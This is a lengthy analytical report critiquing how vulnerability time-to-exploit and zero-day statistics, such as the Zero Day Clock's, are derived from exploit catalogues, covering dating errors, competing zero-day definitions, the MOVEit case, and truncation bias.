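For each flaw, the software looks for the dates of seven events: discovery, the report to the vendor, the vendor's acknowledgement, public disclosure, exploit publication, exploitation and the patch. It reads dates from fields with a defined meaning, and uses free text only when a later revision of an advisory adds a flaw. It ignores records that do not explicitly describe the flaw, because databases also link records for other reasons, such as noting that two flaws are different. If several dates remain for one event, it takes the earliest, since an accurate date shows that the event happened no later than that date. It stores each chosen date with its source, record, field, original value and precision so that readers can trace it.

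Of the 3,758 flaws, 98% had a disclosure date, but only 15.7% had a patch date. None had a public date for when the vendor learned of the flaw. All but two had an exploitation date, and the evidence for those two was newer than the snapshot. However, the exploitation dates were of very different kinds.

| What the exploitation date records | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The day a catalogue listed the flaw | 2,401 | 64% |
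| The first attack that a honeypot or sinkhole saw | 875 | 23% |
| A post in a messaging channel, which a language model classified as a report of exploitation | 343 | 9% |
| A sighting that repeats a catalogue listing | 87 | 2% |
| Other sightings | 50 | 1% |

Under a quarter of the dates are first-hand observations, and all but two of those come from Shadowserver's honeypots. Even a honeypot date is only the latest the first attack could have happened, because a honeypot records only attacks on itself, from the day it starts watching for them. Nobody has measured how often the language model is right about the messaging posts, although each one links to its source.

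Many of the listing dates are also the dates of bulk entries. CISA listed 287 flaws on 3 November 2021, the day it opened its catalogue. An import of Shadowserver's history put 324 entries on 14 October 2023. CIRCL's own system took in 2,523 entries on 19 June 2026 from Previdian, a catalogue that used to be called KEVIntel. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy flagged every day on which a single catalogue listed at least 25 flaws, or on which their system imported that many from one, and found that 1,041 of the exploitation dates, or 28%, fell on such days. For these flaws exploitation had begun earlier, often years earlier. (The launch of a catalogue also bends comparisons between years.)

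Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could answer their original question for only a small set of flaws. Only 590 flaws had both an exploitation date and a patch date, and 135 of those exploitation dates fell on bulk-entry days. Of the remaining 455, the patch came first for 307, exploitation came first for 59, and the order was unknown for 89. For the 59 flaws exploited first, the median time from exploitation to patch was 7.6 days. But for 50 of them the exploitation date was a catalogue listing, and for 42 the patch date came from Red Hat, which distributes other people's software and may package a fix long after the original developers release it. So the 7.6 days mostly measure the time from a catalogue listing to a distributor's fix. A late exploitation date makes this interval too short and a late patch date makes it too long, so users may have been exposed for more or less time than it suggests.

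In the same data, the median time from disclosure to exploitation is 298 days, counting only cases where exploitation followed disclosure and excluding bulk entries. This is one of several estimates.

### Four corrections

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy made their first measurement on 28 October and corrected it four times before publishing. They found each error because they could trace a date back to its record.

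The largest error came from a program that collects entries from the Exploit Database. After a change in CIRCL's categories left none for proofs of concept, the program filed every new exploit as an observed attack. As a result, 2,225 of the 5,620 exploitation dates, or 40%, were dates on which someone had published exploit code. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy refiled them, the number of exploited flaws fell to 3,574, and the number "exploited before disclosure" fell from 458 to 86, a drop of more than 80%. The median delay from exploitation to a later patch fell from 39.5 days to 10.6.

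The Clock's use of exploit code does less harm because its series includes only flaws listed in a KEV catalogue, so a published exploit cannot make an unexploited flaw count as exploited. For flaws published before 2022, however, the exploit code can still supply the recorded date, even if nobody attacked that day.

Another error came from Previdian, which had no listing date for 375 of its 3,302 entries, including some for flaws from as far back as 2008. It gave the CVE record's publication time instead, identical to the second. Treating these copies as listing dates raised the number of flaws exploited before disclosure from 69 to 157, most of them by a fraction of a second. The copies also displaced real honeypot observations, because the software takes the earliest date and some of the copied times were years too early. A copied date doesn't show the latest time by which exploitation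 must have begun, since it has nothing to do with any attack. Under the Clock's rule, every such entry would count as a zero-day. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could recognise these copies only because the times matched exactly, and they acknowledge that they would have missed a placeholder in any other form.

The other two corrections had smaller effects. Shadowserver's first detections had the same dates as its listings, and the software had labelled them as listings. Correcting the labels reclassified 949 of them as first-hand observations. CIRCL had stored SUSE's copies of about 3,600 Red Hat advisories in place of the originals. Restoring the originals moved 49 patch dates earlier and added 12 new ones. The first measurement had shown 79 flaws as exploited before a patch. After all the corrections and a week of new data, 55 of those remained and four others had been added.

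Some disclosure dates were too early, unlike the late CVE record. Vendors sometimes add new flaws to old advisories, so the earliest advisory that mentions a flaw can predate its disclosure. This affected 36 of 3,688 disclosure dates. One flaw from 2026 was dated from a 2024 advisory, which increased the recorded time from disclosure to patch from 21 days to 744. Correcting late CVE dates by searching for the earliest mention can introduce the same error.

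None of the errors corrected in the first measurement were arithmetic, so an audit like the one on the Clock's site, which repeats the calculation on the same inputs, would not have caught them.

### Days without hours

Most catalogues record the day of an event but not the time. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore treat such a date as any moment in that day, in Coordinated Universal Time. If a flaw's attack and patch are both dated 3 March, the attack may have come almost a day before the patch or almost a day after it. They report the order as unknown, which accounts for the 89 flaws they could not sort. Nearly three quarters of their 590 pairs had at least one date without a time. The rule is cautious, but it also treats the times of some events that did happen at midnight, such as scheduled releases, as unknown.

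The Clock counts a flaw as a zero-day if its publication and attack dates are the same, so it groups a flaw published at 9 a.m. and attacked at 5 p.m. with flaws that attackers had been using in secret.

Pairs of dates one day apart have a subtler problem. If a CVE record comes out at 8 p.m. on Monday and a catalogue lists the flaw on Tuesday, a computer treats the listing as made at midnight and reports an interval of four hours. But the listing may have gone up at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, 21 hours after publication. This kind of subtraction produces medians of half a day or four hours, such as those the Clock has given for 2024, and they depend partly on what time of day the NVD publishes.

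VulnCheck's code rounds every interval down to whole days. If its publication dates include a time and its listing dates do not, the code gives the flaw in this example an interval of zero days, even though the catalogue listed it the day after publication. VulnCheck would then count the flaw in the percentage it reports for zero days or less.

An error of up to a day made no difference when the median time-to-exploit was 771 days. For a cohort with a median of zero, the error can be as large as the interval being measured, and readers cannot tell from the data whether an attack came an hour before disclosure or an hour after.

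### Dating attacks from stored traffic

Researchers can avoid relying on the catalogues by recording internet traffic continuously and searching it later. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, did this with a network telescope, a set of internet addresses that offer no real service and record whatever arrives. They rented about 300 servers at a time from Amazon's cloud and replaced each one after about ten minutes with another at a new address. From March 2021 to March 2023 they collected three terabytes of traffic at five million addresses.

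Pauley and colleagues then ran Cisco's detection rules over the whole archive, including traffic older than the rules, which Shadowserver does not do. Because a rule can match harmless traffic, they checked by hand the matches that predated their rule and dropped flaws whose rules gave false alarms. This left 146,000 attack attempts on 63 flaws.

CISA's catalogue listed 44 of the 63 flaws. For 26 of the 44, the telescope had recorded an attack before CISA's listing, and for half, more than 30 days before. Part of this lead is an artefact, since CISA's catalogue opened eight months after the recording began and could not have listed anything earlier. Pauley and colleagues also attribute it to administrative delays and missing data on attacks. For the other 18 flaws, CISA's listing came first. Attackers had already used those flaws somewhere else, so the telescope's dates are also upper bounds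 on when exploitation began.

The method has other gaps. The servers accepted connections but never answered, so they recorded only attacks contained in the first message sent to them. They missed attacks on browsers, on home routers or on one chosen company. Some of the earliest recorded "attacks" were probably aimed at other software and matched a rule by chance. The sample of 63 flaws in two years is also too small to show a yearly trend. But researchers can apply the same rules to every year of stored traffic, and they can't do that with a catalogue for the years before it opened. A longer recording of this kind would therefore be better evidence of a trend than any series of listing dates.

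### Fields that would close the gap

Some of the missing dates already exist. Jericho writes that VulnDB records eight dates for each flaw, including the real disclosure date, the first exploit publication and the first known attack. VulnCheck's paid data, Jericho adds, include the disclosure date for at least some flaws, but the Clock uses the free data. Jericho also argues that CISA must know the date of first exploitation for some of its entries, and that publishing it would help defenders without helping attackers. Pauley and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 to publish a timeline with each flaw, showing whom they told and when, how the fix developed, how widely users had installed it, and when attacks took place.

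GCVE has since written formats for this. The October version of its format for KEV catalogue entries (GCVE, 2026) has separate fields for the earliest known exploitation, the day an authority declared it, the day a collector recorded it and the most recent observation. In a July draft on sightings, GCVE (2026) warns that the time on a sighting may be when somebody recorded it and recommends an extra field for the time of the event. A third format, listed on GCVE's *Best Current Practice (BCP)* page, covers the handling of a flaw, including the vendor's notification, the fix and the first observed exploitation.

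Bonhomme and Dulaunoy argue that these fields, together with dated fixes from the original developers, would supply most of what their study lacked. CIRCL runs GCVE, so they are recommending their own institution's format, but the gap is plain from their data. Use of the formats is voluntary. GCVE (2026) reported in August that seven more organisations, including SUSE, had joined as issuers of its identifiers. Three months later, none of the exploited flaws in CIRCL's data had a date showing when the flaw was reported to its vendor.

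A field for the date of the first attack also helps only if people leave it empty when they don't know the date. GCVE's sample conversion of a CISA entry, for a 2020 flaw in Zyxel firewalls, says exploitation was first seen on 3 November 2021, the day CISA's catalogue opened. Live data has the same problem. CIRCL (2026) holds a record from the former KEVIntel for a flaw in Cisco firewalls. Its "first seen" time is 1 June 2026 at 10:41:10, the same second the catalogue declared the flaw exploited. The record's notes mention a new attack variant that Cisco had learned of on 5 November 2025, almost seven months earlier.

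## What counts as a zero-day

Companies that publish time-to-exploit figures usually also publish a zero-day share, the percentage of exploited flaws that attackers used before some reference event. They disagree about which event to use, and about whether to use the date of the attack or the date of the catalogue listing.

### Five definitions

The "zero" originally stood for the number of days the vendor had had to fix the flaw. Publishers now use at least five definitions, roughly from strict to loose:

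1. Attackers used the flaw before the vendor knew about it. Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, by a security company, opens with this one and adds that no patch may exist yet.
2. Attackers used the flaw before a patch existed. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts zero-days this way in its yearly reviews.
3. Attackers used the flaw before anyone had described it in public. Jericho (2022), in *Let's Talk About 0-days*, took a zero-day to be a flaw the public is unaware of, and complained that people overuse and confuse the term.
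4. Attackers used the flaw on or before the day its CVE record came out. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, VulnCheck's annual report, describes its figures like this.
5. A catalogue listed the flaw on or before the day its CVE record came out. This is the Zero Day Clock's rule. It is also what VulnCheck's published code calculates, whatever the wording of the reports.

Older definitions often did not require an attack. In *Empirical Estimates and Observations of 0Day Vulnerabilities*, McQueen and colleagues (2009) counted any flaw in deployed software that at least one person had discovered and nobody had yet announced or patched. From the lifespans of 491 flaws, they estimated that about 2,500 zero-days existed on any given day in the worst year. Policy writers kept this sense because they were debating secrecy rather than attacks. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017)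 concerns whether a government should keep such flaws secret or disclose them so that vendors can fix them. *Developing an Objective, Repeatable Scoring System for a Vulnerability Equities Process* (Romanosky, 2019), on the same decision, defines zero-days as vulnerabilities without patches.

The move to the CVE record probably happened because other dates are scarce. The CIRCL study found few patch dates and no dates for when vendors learned of a flaw, while nearly every CVE number has a publication date. Anyone calculating a yearly percentage for thousands of flaws therefore has to use the publication date.

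The Clock's zero-day rule also changed during 2026. In February, when proof-of-concept code could still supply the end date, it counted only exploits dated before the NVD entry. By May it also counted same-day cases. By September the site's front page had a new label, "ZeroDay KEV", explained as "KEV issued on the same day or before the CVE". That is a fair description, since it refers to a listing and not an attack.

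Most readers still understand "zero-day" in one of its older senses, and they see the figures without the definition used to count them. Garrity reported that 28.96% of the flaws VulnCheck added in 2025 had been exploited on or before CVE publication day, which Infosecurity Magazine ran under the headline *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). Tom's Hardware took the Clock to show that attackers had used 73.2% of exploited flaws before official disclosure. KnowBe4 told customers that "most exploited vulnerabilities are zero-days". Critical Start defines a zero-day strictly, as a flaw the vendor doesn't know about, but the same document gives a zero-day share of 67.2% for 2026, a number that only the loosest definitions produce.

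### One real flaw and one invented one

MOVEit Transfer is a program that companies use to exchange files. In late May 2023 the criminal group Clop used a previously unknown flaw in it to steal data from organisations including the BBC, British Airways and the pharmacy chain Boots. Many firms investigated, so the dates are unusually reliable.

Burton and Wyre (2023), writing for the security company Rapid7, confirmed break-ins from 27 May and data theft from 28 May. Cybersecurity Dive reported that week that Mandiant, another firm that investigates intrusions, also dated the earliest known attack to 27 May. According to the vendor Progress Software's *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing with the US securities regulator, a customer called about unusual activity on the evening of 28 May. The company warned all customers on 30 May, then released a patch and published its advisory on 31 May. On 1 June,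 CISA issued an alert and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its *MOVEit Transfer security advisory (AV23-303)* (2023), but the flaw still had no CVE number. According to GCVE's *CVE-2023-34362* (2023), a copy of the CVE record with the catalogue entries attached, MITRE reserved the number and published the record on 2 June, and CISA listed the flaw the same day. NVD's *CVE-2023-34362* gives the same publication date.

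For comparison, suppose a vendor publishes an advisory and a patch for a flaw on 1 March. Attackers read the advisory and first use the flaw on 8 March. A catalogue lists it on 12 March. The CVE record comes out late, on 20 March, because somebody forgot to complete it.

| A flaw is a zero-day if... | MOVEit Transfer | Invented flaw |
|---|---|---|
| attackers used it before the vendor knew | Yes, by 1 day | No, at least 7 days after |
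| attackers used it before a patch existed | Yes, by 4 days | No, 7 days after |
| attackers used it before public disclosure | Yes, by 4 days | No, 7 days after |
| attackers used it on or before the day of the CVE record | Yes, by 6 days | Yes, by 12 days |
| a catalogue listed it on or before the day of the CVE record | Yes, same day | Yes, by 8 days |

MOVEit passes every test, but it passes the last one only because CISA listed the flaw quickly. If CISA had listed it on 3 June, the recorded interval would be plus one day, and one of the best-known zero-day attacks of recent years would count as an n-day. It already counts as one on Shadowserver's list, because Shadowserver's honeypots first recorded an attack on MOVEit on 20 October 2023, 140 days after the CVE record. The data attached to the CVE record are also inconsistent. The description mentions attacks in May, but the entry taken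 from CISA gives 2 June as the date exploitation was first seen.

A more accurate date would cause a different problem, because it could remove MOVEit from the Clock's series. Kroll (2023), which also investigated the break-ins, went back through victims' server logs and found that someone had run the same commands on 27 April 2022 and similar ones between 6 and 18 July 2021. The commands retrieved an identifier that showed which organisation owned each server. Kroll concluded that Clop was probably testing ways to exploit the flaw almost two years before the mass theft. It is debatable whether such tests count as exploitation, although CISA's criteria do include attempts. If they count, the interval between first attack and CVE record is minus 401 days on the 2022 date and minus 696 on the 2021 date, both far below the Clock's cut-off of minus 180 days.

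Secret use for that long may be fairly normal. *Before We Knew It* (2012), by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras of the antivirus company Symantec, defines a zero-day attack strictly, as one on a flaw that nobody has publicly disclosed. Bilge and Dumitras took malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and checked records of the files on 11 million computers to see whether any had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 zero-days, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks. On average, the attacks had gone on for 312 days before disclosure, well past the point at which the Clock excludes a case. Eighteen flaws is a small sample, and the method finds only attacks that leave a recognisable file on a customer's computer, but the dates come from stored records of the files themselves.

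The invented flaw shows the opposite error. Customers had a warning and a patch for a week before the first attack, yet both definitions that use the CVE record still count it as a zero-day, by a wider margin than MOVEit. Jericho made the same point in March 2026 with an invented flaw and two versions of its timeline, and reported often finding similar cases in two decades of tracking such dates.

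A negative time-to-exploit therefore doesn't prove that attackers exploited a flaw before it was disclosed. Writing for the vendor StackHawk, Gerlach (2026) conceded in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* that 2026 was a partial year, but argued that a negative average "requires exploitation that actually happened before disclosure". A negative figure requires only an exploit date before the CVE date, which the invented flaw has. The same article uses MOVEit as an example and correctly gives the advisory and the CVE record as two days apart.

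### How far the counts diverge

According to Jericho's comparison, the Zero Day Clock listed 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB listed 89. VulnDB lists more exploited flaws than any of the Clock's sources, so gaps in its coverage are very unlikely to explain the difference. Jericho attributes it mainly to inaccurate dates, which cause ordinary flaws to be counted as zero-days. Jericho works on VulnDB and calls its numbers "considerably more accurate", but doesn't claim they are absolutely correct.

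Google's count gives some support to the lower figure. Google Threat Intelligence Group tracked 90 zero-days disclosed in 2025, which Critical Start describes as a 15% increase, so the 2024 figure must have been about 78. That is close to VulnDB's 89 and about a quarter of the Clock's 320. (The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Google and VulnDB's analysts read many of the same public reports.)

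Nobody has published a breakdown of the 320. GCVE's catalogue comparison page, run by CIRCL, counts only flaws that a catalogue listed before the CVE record came out, excluding same-day cases. There were 111 of these among 3,090 exploited flaws, or under 4%, and 61 among the 1,730 on CISA's list. Zero Day Clock reports a zero-day share of 37% for all years together. The two shares are not directly comparable, because GCVE's data leave out VulnCheck's catalogue and include many old flaws that CISA entered in bulk. Still, listings that precede the CVE record seem to be rare, and many of the Clock's zero-days are probably same-day ties, early VulnCheck listings or flaws dated by exploit code.

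Percentages are harder to compare than counts. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* reports that n-days make up over 80% of the exploited flaws the company tracked over the past four years, which leaves less than 20% for zero-days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate* specifies that this is a share of the entries in VulnDB. The Clock's zero-day share for 2026 was 68%. Taken at face value, the two figures lead to opposite conclusions about whether defenders should worry more about known or unknown flaws.

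Part of the contradiction comes from the 2026 cohort, which was small and only a few months old. By September, the site's chart last showed 134 zero-days among 485 exploited flaws, or 28%. The Clock's table for 2022 to 2025, about the same period as Flashpoint's figure, works out to roughly 45%.

Another part of the difference comes from the denominator. The Clock divides by the exploited flaws numbered in a given year, while VulnCheck divides by all flaws, including old ones, for which it first saw evidence of exploitation in that year. The two sources have almost the same number of zero-days for 2025 despite their different percentages. The Clock has 54% of 483 flaws, or about 261, and VulnCheck has 28.96% of 884, or 256. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) puts the share for the first half of 2026 at 23.43%, lower than the year before.

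With the wider denominator, the loose definition gives 23 to 29% and Flashpoint's gives under 20%. The remaining gap is modest, but the percentages come from different lists. Jericho counts 1,533 zero-days among the 6,810 exploited flaws in VulnDB since its beginning, or 23%.

Flashpoint defines an n-day as a publicly disclosed flaw that an organisation has not yet patched or otherwise dealt with. Under that definition, the MOVEit flaw was a zero-day for the companies Clop stole from on 28 May and an n-day for any company that still hadn't patched it in July. So one has to know whether a count is based on the first attack on a flaw or on later ones.

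The Clock's picture does fit one group of products, the firewalls, remote-access gateways and other security software at the edge of a network. Flashpoint counted 52 zero-days and 37 n-days in these products in 2025, a zero-day share of 58%. These devices have to face the internet to work, so attackers can reach them from anywhere. An organisation that plans mainly around such equipment would be right to assume that the next attack may come before a patch is available.

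The loosest definition can even give the smaller number for early years. FireEye Mandiant studied flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019 and found that most exploitation took place before the patch or within a few days of it. The Clock's zero-day share for flaws numbered in 2018 is 19%. Mandiant's finding is not a zero-day share, because it includes attacks shortly after the patch, and its analysts mostly see attacks that incident responders are called in to handle. But a catalogue that opened in late 2021 could not have listed a 2018 flaw on time, however early the attack. The fifth definition therefore misses real zero-days in the old cohorts and counts false ones in the new cohorts, so the share would be expected to rise from these errors alone.

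The strict counts have their own weakness because they include only the zero-days somebody caught. Project Zero, a Google team that keeps a public list of zero-day exploits found in real attacks, calls the detection rate a key unknown. It treats each entry as a failure by the attacker and warns against comparing platforms, because an attack on a phone may be much harder to notice than one on a desktop computer. The rise in Google's count from about 78 to 90 could reflect more attacks or slightly better detection.

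### Which definition suits which decision

The argument for a loose definition takes the defender's point of view. If intruders break into a company's server before the company has a patch or a warning, it makes no difference to the company whether the vendor already knew about the flaw. Garrity uses the CVE date as a proxy for when defenders often become aware of a flaw, which is realistic for many organisations. Flashpoint notes that most traditional security tools depend on CVE numbers, so a scanner may not report a flaw until the flaw has a number. Defenders also have practically no notice of an attack at 5 p.m. on the day of publication.

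This is a good argument for counting from the first warning or the first patch, but a weaker one for counting from the CVE record. Progress Software warned MOVEit customers three days before the CVE record was published, and two governments warned them one day before. Garrity acknowledged to Infosecurity Magazine that vendors had disclosed some of the flaws in public advisories. For the invented flaw, a company that subscribed to the vendor's advisories had 19 more days of notice than the statistic implies.

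The median time to fix a catalogued flaw is 43 days, so most organisations are as exposed to an attack on day five as to one on day zero. A planner concerned with time to patch could reasonably group such attacks as "too fast to patch". That category would be useful, but it would not measure how often attackers find flaws that nobody else knows of.

The strictest definition is the right one for that last question. The choice matters for claims about AI because a model that helps attackers discover unknown flaws should increase the number exploited before the vendor knew. A model that helps them turn a published patch into an exploit would shorten the delay for n-days and could leave that number unchanged. A count that combines these flaws with n-days can't separate the two effects.

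An agency that sets patching deadlines needs to know how many flaws attackers use before a patch exists, because a deadline can't prevent those early attacks. A MOVEit customer who installed the patch within an hour of its release was still four days behind the first attacks. For such flaws, money is better spent on keeping systems off the open internet or detecting theft in progress.

Investigators care most about the date of public disclosure, because from then on they know what to look for. How long the flaw was exploited before that date determines how far back they need to search. Progress Software told its customers to check for unauthorised access over at least the previous 30 days. That period covered the mass theft but not the much earlier tests in Kroll's logs.

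The CVE date is the right reference for an organisation deciding whether it can wait for CVE records or should also read vendors' advisories. If attackers are already using more than a quarter of newly exploited flaws when the record appears, waiting is a bad idea.

Whether a catalogue lists a flaw on or before its CVE date depends mainly on how fast the catalogue's staff work. If CISA halved the time it takes to list a flaw, a larger share of its catalogue would count as zero-days under this definition, even though defenders would be better off.

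## How incomplete follow-up produces a downward trend

Two errors can make a yearly time-to-exploit series fall steeply even if attackers behave the same way every year. The catalogues opened years after the older flaws were published, which makes those cohorts look slower than they were. Recent cohorts look faster than they will turn out to be because the slow attacks on them have not happened yet.

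### Old flaws in young catalogues

Suppose a vendor published a flaw on 1 June 2018 and attackers first used it ten days later. CISA's catalogue opened on 3 November 2021. If the flaw was listed that day and a study uses the listing date as the date of first exploitation, the study will record a time-to-exploit of 1,251 days instead of 10.

CISA could not list anything before the catalogue existed, so the opening date sets a minimum for every older flaw that depends on it:

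recorded interval ≥ opening date − publication date

The minimum is 1,221 days for a flaw published on 1 July 2018, 856 for the same date in 2019, 490 in 2020 and 125 in 2021. A chart of these minimums alone would show time-to-exploit falling by 90% in three years.

The Zero Day Clock avoids part of the problem by using the dates of public exploit code for some flaws published before 2022. A flaw published in 2018 and dated by a CISA listing has an interval of at least 1,038 days, but the Clock's median for 2018 is 771 days. So at least about half of the 2018 flaws must have end dates earlier than CISA's catalogue, and the catalogue's launch can have inflated only the other intervals. That inflation could still raise the median a lot, because each flaw whose short interval was inflated counts above the median instead of below it.

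The cloud security company Aviatrix measured the delay only for flaws in CISA's catalogue, covering all 1,612 entries up to 5 June 2026. It grouped the entries by the year CISA listed them, not the year of the flaw.

| Year of listing | Flaws | Median delay (days) | Mean delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from November) | 311 | 468 | 600 |
| 2022 | 555 | 1,484 | 1,723 |
| 2023 | 187 | 15 | 440 |
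| 2024 | 186 | 35 | 475 |
| 2025 | 245 | 30 | 513 |
| 2026 (to 5 June) | 128 | 44 | 722 |

During 2022, CISA was still entering flaws from as far back as 2010. Once it had worked through them, the median fell from 1,484 days to 15 in a single year. That drop reflects the end of the backlog rather than a hundredfold increase in attackers' speed. The median has stayed above 15 days since, and the mean has stayed above a year because CISA keeps adding old flaws, including 74 that it added ten years or more after publication.

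The same catalogue can therefore support a headline opposite to the Clock's. In *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, Heaton (2026) found a median delay of 272 days across 1,656 of CISA's entries, with 46.9% of the flaws listed more than a year after publication. Heaton, who writes for the technology consultancy Steelwise, concludes that companies worry too much about new flaws. The bulk entries of 2021 and 2022 account for much of the 272-day median, just as missing attacks account for some of the Clock's median of zero.

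Leaving out flaws published before the catalogue opened removes the launch effect, but the remaining series begins in late 2021 and cannot support any claim about 2018.

### Attacks that have not happened yet

If attackers first use a 2026 flaw in 2029, it will join the 2026 cohort with an interval of about three years. Until then it is missing, and the cohort's average includes only the flaws that attackers used quickly. Statisticians call this right truncation, meaning that a dataset contains only the cases whose final event happened before a cut-off date.

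Epidemiologists faced this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) discusses people who had died by 5 April 2020. A patient whose symptoms began on 20 March is included only if they died within 16 days, and one whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died within five. The average time from symptoms to death in this group is therefore shorter for those who fell ill later, even if the disease kills at the same speed throughout.

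A hypothetical group of attackers whose behavior never changes can show the size of the effect. Of the flaws they will ever exploit, they hit 30% ten days before publication, 15% ten days after it, 25% after 180 days and 30% after 1,500 days. The share in the last group is close to Heaton's count, in which a quarter of CISA's entries took more than 1,403 days, though the catalog's launch inflates that figure.

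| Follow-up | Eventual attacks in the data | Mean (days) | Median (days) | Zero-day share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 494 | 180 | 30% |
| One year | 70% | 62 | 10 | 43% |
| 90 days | 45% | −3 | −10 | 67% |

After one year of follow-up, the 1,500-day group is missing, so the mean is (0.30 × −10 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.25 × 180) / 0.70, or 62 days. The zero-day share rises from 30% to 43% because the same early attacks are divided by a smaller total.

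Now suppose that these attackers face a new batch of flaws every 1 January, and someone charts the results by year on 1 April 2026. The mean time-to-exploit is 494 days for the 2018 to 2022 cohorts, 62 days for those of 2023 to 2025, and minus 3 days for 2026. Across the same three groups, the zero-day share rises from 30% to 43% to 67%. On the Clock's real chart, it rises from 19% to 68%.

Truncation cannot explain all of the Clock's decline. Its median fell from 771 days to 68 between the 2018 and 2021 cohorts, and every flaw from those years had at least four years in which to be exploited. The launch effect is a more likely explanation for that drop. Truncation matters most for the last two or three cohorts, which are also the ones the headlines are based on.

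For 2025 the Clock had 483 exploited flaws, about 261 of them with intervals at or below zero, so about 40 more slow attacks (8% of the cohort) would lift the median above zero. If the 2025 cohort grows to 620 flaws, the size of the 2024 cohort, and all the added flaws are slow ones, its zero-day share would fall from 54% to 42%. The median would probably still be short, because *Certifying Ghosts* reports figures that put 58% of the 2025 cohort at an interval of 24 hours or less. Truncation on this scale can therefore raise the median above zero, but not back to 68 days.

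The bias also grows when the number of cases is rising, because a larger share of the sample is then recent. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* explains this effect for epidemics. Vulnerability disclosures are rising too. By Aviatrix's count, the NVD published 49,972 records in 2025, and the Clock counted 57,883 new ones in the first eight months of 2026.

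The warning about incomplete follow-up was slow to reach people who used the numbers. An early method page of Zero Day Clock listed four limitations but not this one. Later versions state that it biases the 2025 and 2026 figures downwards, but the yearly series remained uncorrected. On 22 July Cembalest (2026) reprinted the series in *Patchmageddon*, a report for clients of J.P. Morgan's asset management arm, and wrote that the mean and median had both "fallen to zero days", without mentioning incomplete follow-up.

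### Can missing data make an average negative?

Gerlach's StackHawk article reported that the 2026 mean had gone negative. Gerlach granted that the missing slow attacks bias the mean downwards, but argued that this bias "can only pull a number toward zero" and "cannot manufacture a negative one".

The invented attackers are a counterexample. Their true mean is 494 days, and with 90 days of follow-up it comes out at minus 3. If T is the time from publication to first attack, the mean that an analyst sees after w days of follow-up is

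E[T | T ≤ w]

that is, the average over attacks that came within w days. On the day of publication, w is zero, and the only exploited flaws anyone can count are those that attackers have already used. The mean therefore starts at zero or below and can only rise as w grows. This holds for every cohort. Had somebody run complete catalogues in 2018 and calculated the mean early enough, it would have been negative for that year too.

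Gerlach is right that, for an individual flaw, truncation cannot turn an attack after publication into one before it, although a late CVE record can. A negative mean therefore requires some negative intervals, but not many, and it is weak evidence of what the mean will be in five years. Gerlach expects the 2026 figure to change in size but keep its sign, whereas the mean for the invented attackers changes sign on day 180.

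The figure is a trimmed mean, which can fall below zero even when most flaws are not attacked before disclosure. Gerlach also infers that the bulk of the distribution must have moved to before disclosure day, because trimming stops a handful of extreme cases from dragging the mean below zero. Trimming does protect against a handful of outliers, but not against a larger minority of early attacks. Suppose that, of 100 flaws, 20 have an interval of minus 30 days, 60 have zero and 20 have plus 5. The Clock's rule drops the five lowest and the five highest, and the mean of the other 90 is about minus 4 days, although only a fifth of the flaws had an attack before disclosure.

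The movement of the 2026 mean is a better argument for Gerlach's side. If only follow-up changes, a cohort's mean should rise as the year goes on. Had the invented attackers faced a steady stream of flaws from 1 January 2026, the mean would have been minus 4 days on 11 May and plus 17 days on 21 August. The Clock's mean instead fell overall. It was 1.6 days when Jericho looked in March and 2.4 days in the table the site audited in May. An anonymous wiki copied a figure of 9 hours from a slightly larger dataset, and by late August Gerlach had minus 23 hours.

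Some of this movement comes from revisions. The March figure and the May table are both based on 3,515 flaws, so dates or rules probably changed between them. Old cohorts moved further than 2026 did. The mean for 2023 is 4.9 months in the wiki's copy and 4.2 months in Gerlach's article, a difference of about three weeks. The 2026 mean fell by less than three and a half days, from 2.4 days to minus 23 hours.

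The way Epp forms the cohorts may also contribute. Suppose attackers start using a flaw in January 2026, the vendor reserves a 2026 CVE number for it, and the record is published in June. The interval is about minus 150 days, but the flaw cannot enter the data until June because it has no publication date before then. A flaw with the same interval whose record was published in January 2026 would have been under attack since August 2025 and would probably have a 2025 number. A cohort defined by CVE number therefore lacks its most negative intervals at the start of the year and gains them later, which lowers the mean while the slow attacks raise it.

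It is also possible that attackers really did use more flaws before publication in 2026. Nobody has published the cohort month by month, so outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart. Truncation alone would have moved the mean in the opposite direction, so something else must also have affected the 2026 figures. Those figures still exclude any slow attacks yet to come.

### A curve that has to reach zero

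Tom's Hardware described another of the Clock's charts, a "survival curve" showing what share of each cohort of flaws attackers had not yet exploited a given number of days after publication. The article reported that no flaw from 2026 remained unexploited after six weeks, compared with about 24% of the flaws from 2025. This gives the impression that attackers now exploit every flaw within six weeks.

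The curve had to reach zero because it included only flaws that attackers had already exploited. It does so at the longest interval in the set, and no interval can be longer than the cohort has been public. For the invented attackers, the curve of a 90-day-old cohort reaches zero on day 10, when they have yet to exploit 55% of the flaws they will eventually exploit. The 2025 curve must also reach zero, but it does so later because its flaws have been public for longer.

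Aviatrix counted 30,624 NVD records published in 2026 by 5 June, and the Clock's spring table had 44 exploited flaws for the year. Well over 99% of the 2026 flaws had no recorded attack at six weeks or at any other time, so if the 2026 curve covered all published flaws, it would stay near the top of the chart.

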